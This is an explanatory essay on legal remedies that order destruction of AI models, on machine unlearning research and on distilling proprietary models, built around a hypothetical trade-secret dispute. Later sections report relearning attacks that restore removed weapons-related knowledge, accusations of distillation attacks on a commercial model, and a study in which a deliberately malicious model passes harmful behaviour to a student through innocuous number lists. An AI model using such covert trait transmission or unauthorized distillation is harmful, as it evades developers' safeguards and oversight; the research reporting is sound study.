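The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. It had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users while falsely claiming that it collected no identifying information. It then trained algorithms on the data to target political and commercial advertisements. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came from the data "in whole or in part", according to *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) by the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend. The firm was already bankrupt and did not contest the case.

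The FTC then put similar wording into a series of settlements:

| Company and year | What the FTC accused it of | What it had to destroy, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of its photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Models developed with those photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collecting children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | Models developed with that data |
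| Ring, 2023 | Mishandling customers' home video recordings | Models developed by reviewing and labeling the recordings, unless this was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Breaking the children's privacy law with its education software | Models developed with the children's data |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Using a face-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Models derived from customers' photos and videos |
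| X-Mode Social, 2024 | Selling sensitive location data | Models and other products made from specified data |
| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing histories after promising to block tracking | Models and software based on that data |
| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, January 2025 | Selling sensitive location data | Models and other products made from specified data |

Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that deleting Everalbum's photos alone would have left the company with everything its software had learned from them. Everalbum had mixed its users' photos with publicly available ones, so the order needed the words "in part" to cover models trained on both.

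Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models and to send the FTC a statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. No outside examiner had to find and erase them, as one did with Xuechen Li's files. The FTC can demand records later and seek penalties if it learns that a company has broken an order, but it first needs a reason to look. Complete deletion also makes later checks harder. If Everalbum had released a suspiciously good new model a month afterwards, an expert could have run a lineage test only if somebody still had the old one. To make such a test possible, a court could have a neutral party hold a sealed copy.

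The FTC has not used the remedy in every case where it might have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of breaking the children's privacy law by keeping recordings of children talking to Alexa, which Amazon used to train its voice recognition. The resulting order barred Amazon from training on recordings it should have deleted, but let it keep the models it already had. In 2019, before the Cambridge Analytica order, the agency fined Google for harvesting children's data on YouTube. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not remove the value the data had added to YouTube's algorithm.

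Courts have hardly tested these orders. Judges signed some of the settlements, but only to approve terms that both sides had accepted. When Wilf-Townsend published his article, no court had ruled on whether the FTC can order a company to destroy a model, and no statute or regulation dealt specifically with the remedy. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for past violations. A company might cite that ruling to challenge an order to destroy a model, because the remedy has "disgorgement" in its name. Wilf-Townsend thinks the argument should fail, because deleting a model involves no payment and prevents future use.

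The FTC may stop asking for model deletion before a court rules on it. In 2025 it set aside its own 2024 settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The Rytr order did not require model deletion, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) describes the decision as a sign that the agency will be more cautious about AI cases. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The agency still makes companies delete data. That June it ordered an education technology company to delete data it did not need, after a breach exposed the personal information of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After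 Student Data Breach*, 2026).

### How a model was made and how it is used

The Rite Aid order differs from the others in the table because the company's main offense was how it used a model. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), Christina Lee of George Washington University argues that the FTC and its imitators have turned one remedy into two. Data-based deletion is meant to keep a company from profiting from a wrong committed while making a model, such as training it on illegally collected data. Use-based deletion responds to harm caused by using a model, even one made lawfully, and works more like the recall of a dangerous product.

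An order to destroy models derived from particular data may not cover the model that caused the harm. Rite Aid got its face-recognition system from another company, and the order covered models derived from the photos and videos that Rite Aid had collected. The model that misidentified its customers was not necessarily one of them. If the supplier had built its system on other data, the order would not have stopped it from selling that system to other shops.

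Alder's complaint is about how Birch made its models. Birch's customers may be happy with them, and their answers put nobody at risk. Deleting the models could hurt customers who did nothing wrong. If a hospital has built its scheduling software on one of them, deletion breaks the software, although the hospital gained nothing from the theft. Lee warns that deletion can burden innocent companies along the supply chain while doing little harm to the guilty one. She also objects to assuming that the company would otherwise have had no model. Without Alder's data, Birch might have bought a similar dataset and trained a slightly worse model, so the fair comparison is with that model.

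Her distinction also clarifies what a court would need to check afterwards. If the problem is a harmful use, Birch could show that it has fixed the problem by demonstrating how the model now behaves. If the problem is the model's origin, the model's behavior can't show that it has been fixed, so the court has to look at training records.

### What deletion would take from Birch

Deletion helps Alder most when Birch has copied the weights. If Birch destroys the original file, the adapted model and all the backups, it can regain the same abilities only by stealing the weights again or paying for its own training run. The order has to cover every adaptation, since Birch may have one version for customer service, another for programmers and a compressed one that runs on phones.

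An order to destroy a model cannot recover copies that have left the company. If Birch had published the adapted weights for anyone to download, an order against Birch would not bind the people who had downloaded them. Wilf-Townsend makes this point about Meta's Llama, an openly released model with millions of copies and tens of thousands of developers who have built software on it. Birch might also have used the adapted model to write training examples for another model. Those examples are ordinary text, so nobody could recognize them as Alder's just by reading them. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover them and anything trained on them, but an examiner would need Birch's records to find them.

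Suppose instead that the engineer had brought Alder's training data, including the examples that Alder paid specialists to write, and that Birch had trained a new model on it. This is the closest match to the FTC's cases. If Birch destroys the model and the data, it loses both the abilities that came from the data and the means to recreate them. It can still train a replacement on its own data, but the replacement will be worse to the extent that Alder's data mattered. Birch may lose far more than the advantage it took, because it also loses everything the model learned from lawful data.

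Deleting only Alder's data would cost Birch much less than discarding the model, but the abilities would remain in the weights. A judge has to choose between the two unless Birch can remove the data's effect without discarding the model, which is the aim of machine unlearning.

Deletion accomplishes least against the model that Birch trained with the remembered recipe, because Birch loses nothing of Alder's that it would miss. Birch's engineers still know the settings, and the records of the first run probably make a second one easier. Birch has to pay for another training run and loses sales in the meantime, but it doesn't have to learn to do without the recipe.

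An order to delete a model can achieve little. In the earlier example, if the judge orders only deletion in month eight, Birch can start another three-month development the same day and have a replacement by month eleven, a month before an honest competitor would have launched. The replacement might be better than the original, since computing gets cheaper and Birch has learned from its first customers.

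Alder could then sue over the second model, but it would have to prove again that Birch used the recipe, and this time Birch's engineers would know which records Alder's lawyers had relied on. The order therefore also has to forbid Birch from training with the recipe for long enough to cancel its head start. Deletion is still useful alongside such a ban because it stops Birch from selling the model it has already trained.

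### When deletion costs more than the wrong

Wilf-Townsend mainly objects to the phrase "in whole or in part". He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because a company must destroy a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful, even if that fraction didn't affect what the model can do.

His example uses GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reportedly trained it on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, so their share is

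1,180,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000009 percent.

Training GPT-4 cost $78 million by one estimate. If every token had contributed equally, Shakespeare's works would account for about $7 of that, and a 500-word blog post (roughly 670 tokens) for less than half a cent. Under the FTC's wording, OpenAI could still be ordered to destroy the whole model because it unlawfully used one blog post.

Tokens do not all contribute equally, as Wilf-Townsend says, and Alder's data is likely to be worth far more than its size suggests. A few million examples written by specialists might be a tiny part of Birch's training data and still be the reason its model can check a tax return, so a judge who counted tokens would badly undervalue them. But a judge might reasonably conclude that a list of web addresses copied from Alder had added almost nothing.

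The threat of deletion can also distort a settlement. Suppose Alder's data added $5 million to the value of Birch's model. Replacing the model without that data would cost Birch $80 million in computing and $60 million in profit lost during the wait. Once Alder has a deletion order, Birch would rather pay up to $140 million than obey it, 28 times what the data was worth. Even a weak claim could push a company to settle if losing meant the end of its main product.

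A deletion order in a private lawsuit may therefore not lead to the model's deletion. If the model is worth more to Birch than its destruction is worth to Alder, Birch can pay Alder not to enforce the order. Wilf-Townsend thinks this is reasonable when most of the model's value came from the wrongdoing. A regulator that accepted such a payment would look as if it were selling permission to keep breaking the law. Alder might be satisfied with the money, but Birch would keep the model and everything that Alder's data had taught it.

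He would have a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful material. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the judge should consider whether the company broke the law knowingly, how much each side and the public would suffer, and whether a narrower order would be enough. Such an order might, for example, require the company to train the model further so that it stops producing certain material, or to filter its answers.

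He borrows from the law on buildings that cross a property line to deal with unequal losses. If a builder mistakenly builds a little way onto a neighbor's land, and moving the wall would cost far more than the strip of land is worth, courts have usually let the building stand and made the builder pay. Courts are much less sympathetic to a builder who knew where the line was. The comparison fits a developer that bought a dataset from a supplier without knowing that it contained stolen files. Birch accepted the weights on a drive from a competitor's former engineer, so it is hard to see Birch as an innocent builder.

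This test gives sensible answers for the adapted model, which owes most of its value to Alder, and for a model trained on billions of documents, one of them stolen. It is much less useful for the recipe. Wilf-Townsend was writing about data, and experts have at least some methods for estimating what a set of data contributed to a model, but a recipe affects every step of training. Birch could say the recipe accounts for a few percent of the model's quality, Alder could say the training run would have failed without it, and both might be right.

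### The case for a harsh penalty

Supporters of deletion see its severity as an advantage. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote with two colleagues that the remedy should show companies that unlawful data collection is "not worth it." Companies usually take data to build something with it, so an order to destroy only the data lets them keep what they built. The law professor Tiffany Li calls what remains after the data is deleted an "algorithmic shadow" and proposes giving individuals a right to have it removed.

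The argument is strongest where few offenders are caught. Suppose Birch expects Alder's data to bring in an extra $40 million, and thinks that one such theft in four comes to light. If a court only takes back the $40 million, Birch loses $10 million on average and still comes out $30 million ahead. Theft stops being profitable only if Birch would lose at least $160 million when caught. Even for willful misappropriation, a US court could normally award at most $120 million, which would not be enough.

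Ordering a company to delete a model could make up for a fine that is too small. The court also would not have to put a price on the stolen data, which is often the hardest part of such a case. Deletion would stop the company from earning more from the model, which a fine alone does not do.

Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty may need to be larger than the harm when offenders often escape punishment. But he argues that it should still bear some relation to the harm, and that a model's value does not. Deleting Birch's model would be too weak a penalty to deter the theft if the model were worth $50 million, and thirty times too strong if it were worth $5 billion. If developers feared losing an entire model over a mistake they could not have detected, some might never build one, and the public would lose the benefit.

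Most of that worry concerns accidental copying. A developer cannot trace the origin of every document in a dataset of trillions of tokens, but it can easily avoid loading a competitor's weights onto its servers. The case for deletion is much stronger where managers knew that the material was stolen, and Wilf-Townsend's own test allows a judge to count that knowledge against them. Trade-secret suits involve deliberate copying more often than privacy cases do, though a company that hires one dishonest engineer may know nothing about it. The threat of deletion also has to deter the person deciding whether to steal, and an engineer who takes files to a new job may not care much what happens to her new employer's model.

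### What courts have done

Texas asked for model deletion in a suit against Meta over biometric data, and copyright owners have asked for it in several suits against AI developers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and asked the court to make the company destroy every language model, including GPT, and every training set that contained the newspaper's articles. Four of the first sixteen copyright complaints about generative AI explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, according to a count by the law professor Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend cites.

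These plaintiffs have a clearer statute than Alder would. The Copyright Act says that a court "may order" the destruction of articles that can be used to make unlawful copies, and a model that reproduces newspaper stories word for word arguably fits. But the word "may" leaves the decision to the judge, who would apply the same four-part test as for other injunctions. No court had ruled on such a request by the time Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025. That year, a group of authors settled a class action against Anthropic over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not any models.

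A Beijing case was closer to Alder's because it concerned the inside of a model. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched a feature that turned people into manga characters on live video. It had hired artists to draw the characters and trained a model on the drawings and matching pictures of real people. Seven weeks after the launch, Yiruike added a similar effect to its camera app B612. Douyin accused Yiruike of copying the model's structure and parameters (weights) and asked the court to make it stop, undo the harm and pay more than 5 million yuan, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

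Technical experts compared the two models for the judges and found the same structure and nearly the same parameters in the layers that detect visual patterns. The two effects also produced similar flaws in the pictures. Yiruike said that another company had developed its model independently, but Yiruike produced no adequate records of training or adjustment, so the court inferred that it had used Douyin's model directly. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reported that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the ruling against Yiruike on March 31, 2025, holding that unfair-competition law protected the model's structure and parameters but copyright law did not. The Supreme People's Court later chose the case as an example for other judges.

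According to *科技法治典型案例集*, an official casebook from the Beijing authorities (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), the court ordered Yiruike to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan toward Douyin's costs, about $220,000 in all, and rejected Douyin's other claims. It did not order Yiruike to destroy the model, or even to stop using it, although deletion would have done the most good in a case like this one, where parameters were copied. Yiruike's effect was more than four and a half years old when the appeal ended, so the company might have lost little by giving up the model.

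## Removing knowledge from a model without destroying it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves like one that never saw certain data. If it worked reliably, a judge who thought deletion too harsh could order Birch to use it on a model trained partly on Alder's stolen data, rather than leave the data's effect in the weights. So far, most methods that alter a finished model only make the knowledge harder to reach, and a little further training brings it back.

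### Exact and approximate removal

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and a court could not insist that Birch's altered model match one particular clean model. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) instead compared distributions of models. Birch could, hypothetically, train thousands of models on everything and remove Alder's data from each, then train thousands more without Alder's data. Removal is exact if any given model is equally likely to turn up in either collection.

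Retraining from random weights without the data meets this standard automatically, but it would cost Birch the $80 million in computing from the earlier example. Approximate removal saves money by adjusting the existing weights, and aims only to come close. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) gave "close" a precise meaning, and Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a version of it. Let *U* be the altered model and *R* a model produced from the remaining data alone. For every set *S* of possible models,

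Pr[*U* in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*R* in *S*] + δ, and

Pr[*R* in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*U* in *S*] + δ.

*S* might be the set of all models that answer a certain tax question correctly. ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a model trained without Alder's data has a 10 percent chance of answering correctly, and δ is zero. If ε is 0.1, the altered model's chance must be between about 9 and 11 percent. If ε is 1, it can be from about 4 to 27 percent, and if ε is 10, it can be almost anything.

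A method is "certified" if its inventors have proved that it meets the standard for some stated ε and δ. Most of these proofs assume that the training problem is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point that every run approaches. Training problems for neural networks do not have that shape, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods with proofs that cover neural networks.

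### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to do exact removal with less computation, if the developer plans for it before training. The developer divides its training data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models answer together, for example by majority vote. Each document influences only one model, so removing it means retraining only that model.

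With 20 equal shards, removing data from one shard means retraining about 5 percent of the whole. If the original training cost $80 million, retraining would cost about $4 million. The researchers also cut each shard into 50 slices and saved the model before adding each slice, so that retraining could start from the last version that had not used the unwanted data.

The saving shrinks quickly if the data is scattered. If *k* documents sit in random places, the average number of shards they touch is

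20 × (1 − 0.95^*k*).

Eight documents are spread across about 7 shards, and 39 across about 17. In the experiments, removing 8 records from a simple dataset of purchases was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. Removing 39 images from ImageNet, a large image collection, was only 1.36 times as fast.

Accuracy can also fall, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. It fell by less than 2 percentage points on the simpler tasks but by 19.45 points on ImageNet. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the ImageNet loss to about 2 points, but sharding does not remove what the model learned from that other data.

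Alder's examples would arrive at Birch as one batch, so Birch could have put them all in one shard, but it would have had to decide this before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the technique can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and that it is very expensive for large generative models anyway. An engineer who knows her files are stolen is also unlikely to label them for easy removal. Shards would be more useful to an honest developer that buys data from many suppliers and wants to be able to drop one of them.

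### The usual method for a finished model

Most attempts to remove knowledge from a finished language model involve more training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. The usual unlearning method adjusts them to reduce this quantity instead:

*L*(θ) = −*L*_forget(θ) + λ × *L*_retain(θ).

Here θ stands for the weights, *L*_forget is the loss on Alder's documents, and *L*_retain is the loss on a sample of other text. Because of the minus sign, reducing *L* makes the model worse at predicting Alder's documents. The second term keeps the model from getting worse at all text in the process, and λ sets how much that term counts.

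Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alters the model's internal signals. It pushes the signals produced by the unwanted text toward a random direction and is designed to leave the rest unchanged.

Both methods need only a small sample of text and a short period of training. But the formula doesn't require removing the information from the weights. A small change that makes the model answer badly whenever the subject comes up would satisfy it just as well.

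### Whether the knowledge comes back

An altered model's answers to questions about the removed material are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically the same, even on Korean text. But when they trained both models on more Korean text, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

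Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter definition of removal, under which the altered weights and the removed fact should share no information in the mathematical sense. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method really removes that date, the altered weights should give no clue as to whether the training data said 1948 or 1949.

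To test this, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and measured its accuracy on the others. Because the facts were unrelated, any accuracy that returned on the others had to come from information still in the weights. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and tested three methods, including RMU and the method in the formula above, all tuned to do little damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects. At least 88 percent of the original accuracy returned for facts the model had learned in its main training.

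Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced a new method and compared it with RMU and another existing method on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge. None of the methods was robust, and nearly all of the original performance returned after 200 steps of further training.

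The knowledge can even return by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo the removal. Birch might update its model every few weeks, and an ordinary update could restore what it had honestly tried to remove. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* suggests that developers that control their models can reapply the same alteration after each update. This takes few resources, but the court would have to rely on Birch to do it.

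Much of this research assumes that the developer wants to remove the knowledge and that a stranger who downloads the model wants to recover it. In a trade-secret case, the developer itself may want to recover it. Birch has the weights, the computers and skilled engineers, so a method that only slows down an amateur would not protect Alder.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distance Is Not Enough* against judging removal by how far the weights have moved, because random or destructive changes also move them a long way. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that a model can appear to resist relearning while it has become much worse at learning new tasks. An expert testing Birch's model would therefore also have to train it on an unrelated subject and check that it learned at a normal speed.

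### Methods that last longer

Removal lasts longer when the developer acts before or during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out documents about dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version they dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the training data. In another, a small classifier model first reviewed some of the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones were lost. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

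The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Models with safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when a passage containing it was in the prompt. Birch's engineers could likewise put one of Alder's documents in a prompt, so removing the document's effect from the weights would not make it safe to let them keep the files.

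*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also found that filtering holds up better than later alteration. A model altered with RMU took 50 training steps to regain its original level, while a strictly filtered one took 350. A method that steers unwanted knowledge into a separate part of the weights during training, so that the developer can remove it, did as well as strict filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered out individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion weights, regaining the knowledge after this filtering took 13 times as much text as after RMU, and the gap widened as the models grew.

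Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and then went further. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion weights, the results were:

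| What the researchers did | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtered out documents | 100,000 |
| Filtered out documents, then applied RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtered out individual words | 230,000 |
| Filtered out documents and suppressed the subject during training | 2,090,000 |

Relearning the removed knowledge took about 20 times as much text after the last method as after filtering alone, and the last method had little effect on general ability. But even 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in the original training. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the measures differ. The ability to predict medical text in general is easier to relearn than the ability to answer specific questions. A court would have to decide which of these abilities matters before it could call any removal durable.

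All of these methods would require Birch to train a new model. Lee and colleagues achieved a similar result with less compute by using distillation. They first altered a model so that it no longer showed the unwanted ability, then trained a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The second model learned the abilities the altered model still showed but not the one hidden in it, and it was much slower to relearn the unwanted ability.

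They then tried replacing only part of the old weights. Their method mixes the altered weights with random noise,

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_altered + αβ × *N*,

and trains the damaged model to imitate the altered one until it recovers. *N* is the noise and β sets its strength. Raising α from 0 to 1 washes out more of the old weights, which makes the removal last longer but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. For Birch, this would mean spending $48 million to $64 million instead of $80 million.

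Those results come from small models and artificial tasks, such as removing knowledge of Korean or of multiplication and division. On Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, the method made the unwanted knowledge slower to return but lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 4.88 percent. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015 percent as much as in its original training.

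Alder would also object that the new model copies everything the altered model still does well. If Alder's examples made Birch's model more careful with numbers in general, and the alteration only stopped it from reproducing the examples, the new model would learn to be more careful too.

### What the law can expect

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that people who propose unlearning as a legal remedy often confuse two aims. Removal keeps certain data from influencing the weights. Suppression makes the model less likely to produce certain outputs, for example by training it further or filtering its answers. Suppression can leave the information in the weights, and removal may not prevent the outputs, because a model trained without a document can still produce something very like it.

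Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something that resembles Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs of him. So if Birch retrained without Alder's data and the new model still gave some answers like Alder's, this would not prove Birch had cheated. The model might have learned them from public documents.

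It is also hard to decide what to remove. Suppose Alder's stolen examples taught Birch's model to check tax returns. Stopping the model from repeating those examples would remove too little, because it could still check returns. But removing all its knowledge of tax would also remove what it learned from public tax guides, which Birch was free to use. Retraining without the examples would remove what the model learned from them and keep the rest. An approximate method instead requires someone to choose in advance which texts the model should forget and which it should retain, and Alder and Birch would choose very different ones.

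Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will soon improve enough to remove these difficulties. They recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a company made reasonable best efforts, rather than impose huge fines if its model still produces something similar. The durable results since then mostly depend on retraining all or much of a model, so they give little reason to expect a quick fix for finished models.

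Their advice concerns copyright, privacy and safety, and it needs adjusting for trade secrets. If the harm occurs when a customer reads someone's private details, a filter on the model's answers can prevent much of it. But Alder is also harmed when Birch itself uses the knowledge, and Birch's engineers could run the model without the filter. A judge also has less reason to settle for best efforts when the company knew the data was stolen.

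### What a court could accept as proof

Birch might give the court its altered weights and ask an expert to confirm that Alder's data is gone. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm this from the weights, because different datasets can produce the same ones. In each training step, the developer averages the adjustments suggested by a small batch of examples, and another batch can produce nearly the same average. The researchers showed this with standard models and datasets.

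A training log has the same weakness. Birch could take a real log, replace every batch containing Alder's examples with a lawful batch that has nearly the same effect, and end up with the model it already had. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a suitable procedure, and only if outsiders can check that it did.

Statistical audits can show that removal failed but not that it succeeded. Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose a set of data batches, repeatedly trained models on a random half of them, and applied an unlearning method to each model. They then tried to guess which batches each altered model had trained on. If the guesses are better than chance, some influence remains, and the success rate gives a minimum value for ε.

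The researchers audited several uncertified methods on an image-recognition model. For a method that raises the loss on the unwanted data and then trains on the rest, the audit found a minimum ε of about 80, whereas a useful guarantee needs an ε near 1 or below. For another method, whose proof holds only for bowl-shaped problems, the minimum was 142.5. Two certified methods had minimums close to zero, but for one of them the minimum was about zero even when the researchers set it to guarantee only an ε of 100,000, which is no guarantee at all. A high minimum would therefore be strong evidence against Birch, but a low one could mean that the audit was too weak to find anything. The audit also requires training a model many times, so an expert could test Birch's method on small models but could not repeat an $80 million run.

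The most convincing proof would be a new, supervised training run. Once an examiner had cleared Alder's files out of Birch's training data, Birch would train from new random weights while an independent reviewer recorded the run. If the court had kept a sealed copy of the old model, an expert could also run a lineage test against it. Birch would have to destroy its own backups of the old model.

If Alder's data had contributed only a little, a judge might accept the cheaper method of adding noise to the model and then repairing it. Experts could train two small models, one with Alder's data and one without, put the first through the same procedure, and see whether it then relearned the material faster than the second. They would also have to show that the procedure works on a model as large as Birch's. A demonstration that the model fails to answer questions about Alder's data should count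 for very little.

### Why there is nothing to unlearn in a recipe

Unlearning needs a set of data to remove and a larger set to keep. The model that Birch adapted from Alder's weights leaves almost nothing to keep, since most of its ability comes from Alder's training. Removing Alder's contribution would leave Birch with about as much as deleting the model would.

The model that Birch trained with the remembered recipe has the opposite problem. Birch used its own data, so there are no Alder documents to remove. If Birch retrained on the same data with the same recipe, the new models would follow the same distribution as the old one. The model therefore already meets the exact standard, as Bourtoule and colleagues define it, without any change to its weights.

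A judge could instead ask for a comparison with the model Birch would have trained if it had never learned the recipe. That requires the same uncertain estimate as measuring a head start, and no unlearning method is designed to make it. Bogen and colleagues note that removal works on separate pieces of training data and cannot target patterns a model has learned across many of them. A recipe determines how the model learns from all of its data, so it is neither a piece of data nor one of those patterns.

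If Birch had trained an internal chatbot on Alder's written notes about the recipe, retraining the chatbot without the notes would remove their influence on it. But the models Birch had already trained by following those notes would be just as good as before.

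## Capabilities copied through a model's answers

Even if Birch had never hired Alder's engineer, it could have gained some of the capabilities of Alder's model by opening an account, asking the model a great many questions and training its own model on the replies. Engineers call this distillation. They call the model that answers the teacher and the model trained on the answers the student.

### From questions to a trained student

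Birch picks the ability it wants, such as checking tax returns, and writes thousands of questions that call for it. A program sends the questions to Alder's service and saves the answers, and Birch throws out the bad ones. Alibaba's researchers, for example, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

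Finally, Birch trains the student on the pairs of questions and answers. If *x*ᵢ is a question and *y*ᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *p*_θ is the probability that the student would give that answer. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to reply as the teacher did.

The resulting weights are Birch's own. Birch never sees Alder's weights, which stay on Alder's servers. But Birch's model still acquires the ability to check tax returns, because it learns from answers that work through them line by line.

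Birch can also use the teacher as a judge. The student writes several answers, Alder's model grades them, and training rewards the student for the ones with high marks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of giving Claude grading tasks for this purpose.

Developers distill their own models all the time to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to somebody else's model without permission.

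### How much ability carries over

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, AsiaOne reported. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. Their paper, *O1 Replication Journey*, reports that a model trained this way beat o1-preview, an early release of o1, on a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Qwen was already a strong model, though, and the training examples were about mathematics.

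Models trained on another model's answers do much worse on tasks those answers don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had mostly learned its style and had closed little or none of the gap on tasks outside the collected answers.

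How much a student learns also depends on how much of its reasoning the teacher reveals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some developers show customers only a summary of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports that in Anthropic's measurements, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. With summaries it scored 71.8 percent, or 8.6 points lower. Calculating the student's total gain from Claude would also require its score before the training.

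### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In those experiments, the student learned from answers that visibly contained the skill. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up a trait from answers that don't visibly contain it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on about ten thousand of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

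The researchers repeated this with a teacher they had made broadly malicious by training it on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful replies to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions. Students of well-behaved teachers almost never did.

The effect appeared when teacher and student began from the same or nearly the same weights, and mostly vanished when they came from different model families. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If both models start from the same weights, one small enough training step toward the teacher's output, on any subject, cannot move the student further from the teacher. Putting the number lists in a prompt, without any training, did not produce the effect.

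Alder and Birch each started training from their own random numbers, so Birch would not normally pick up anything this way. It could if it had started from Alder's stolen weights or trained several copies of one of its own models on each other's output.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

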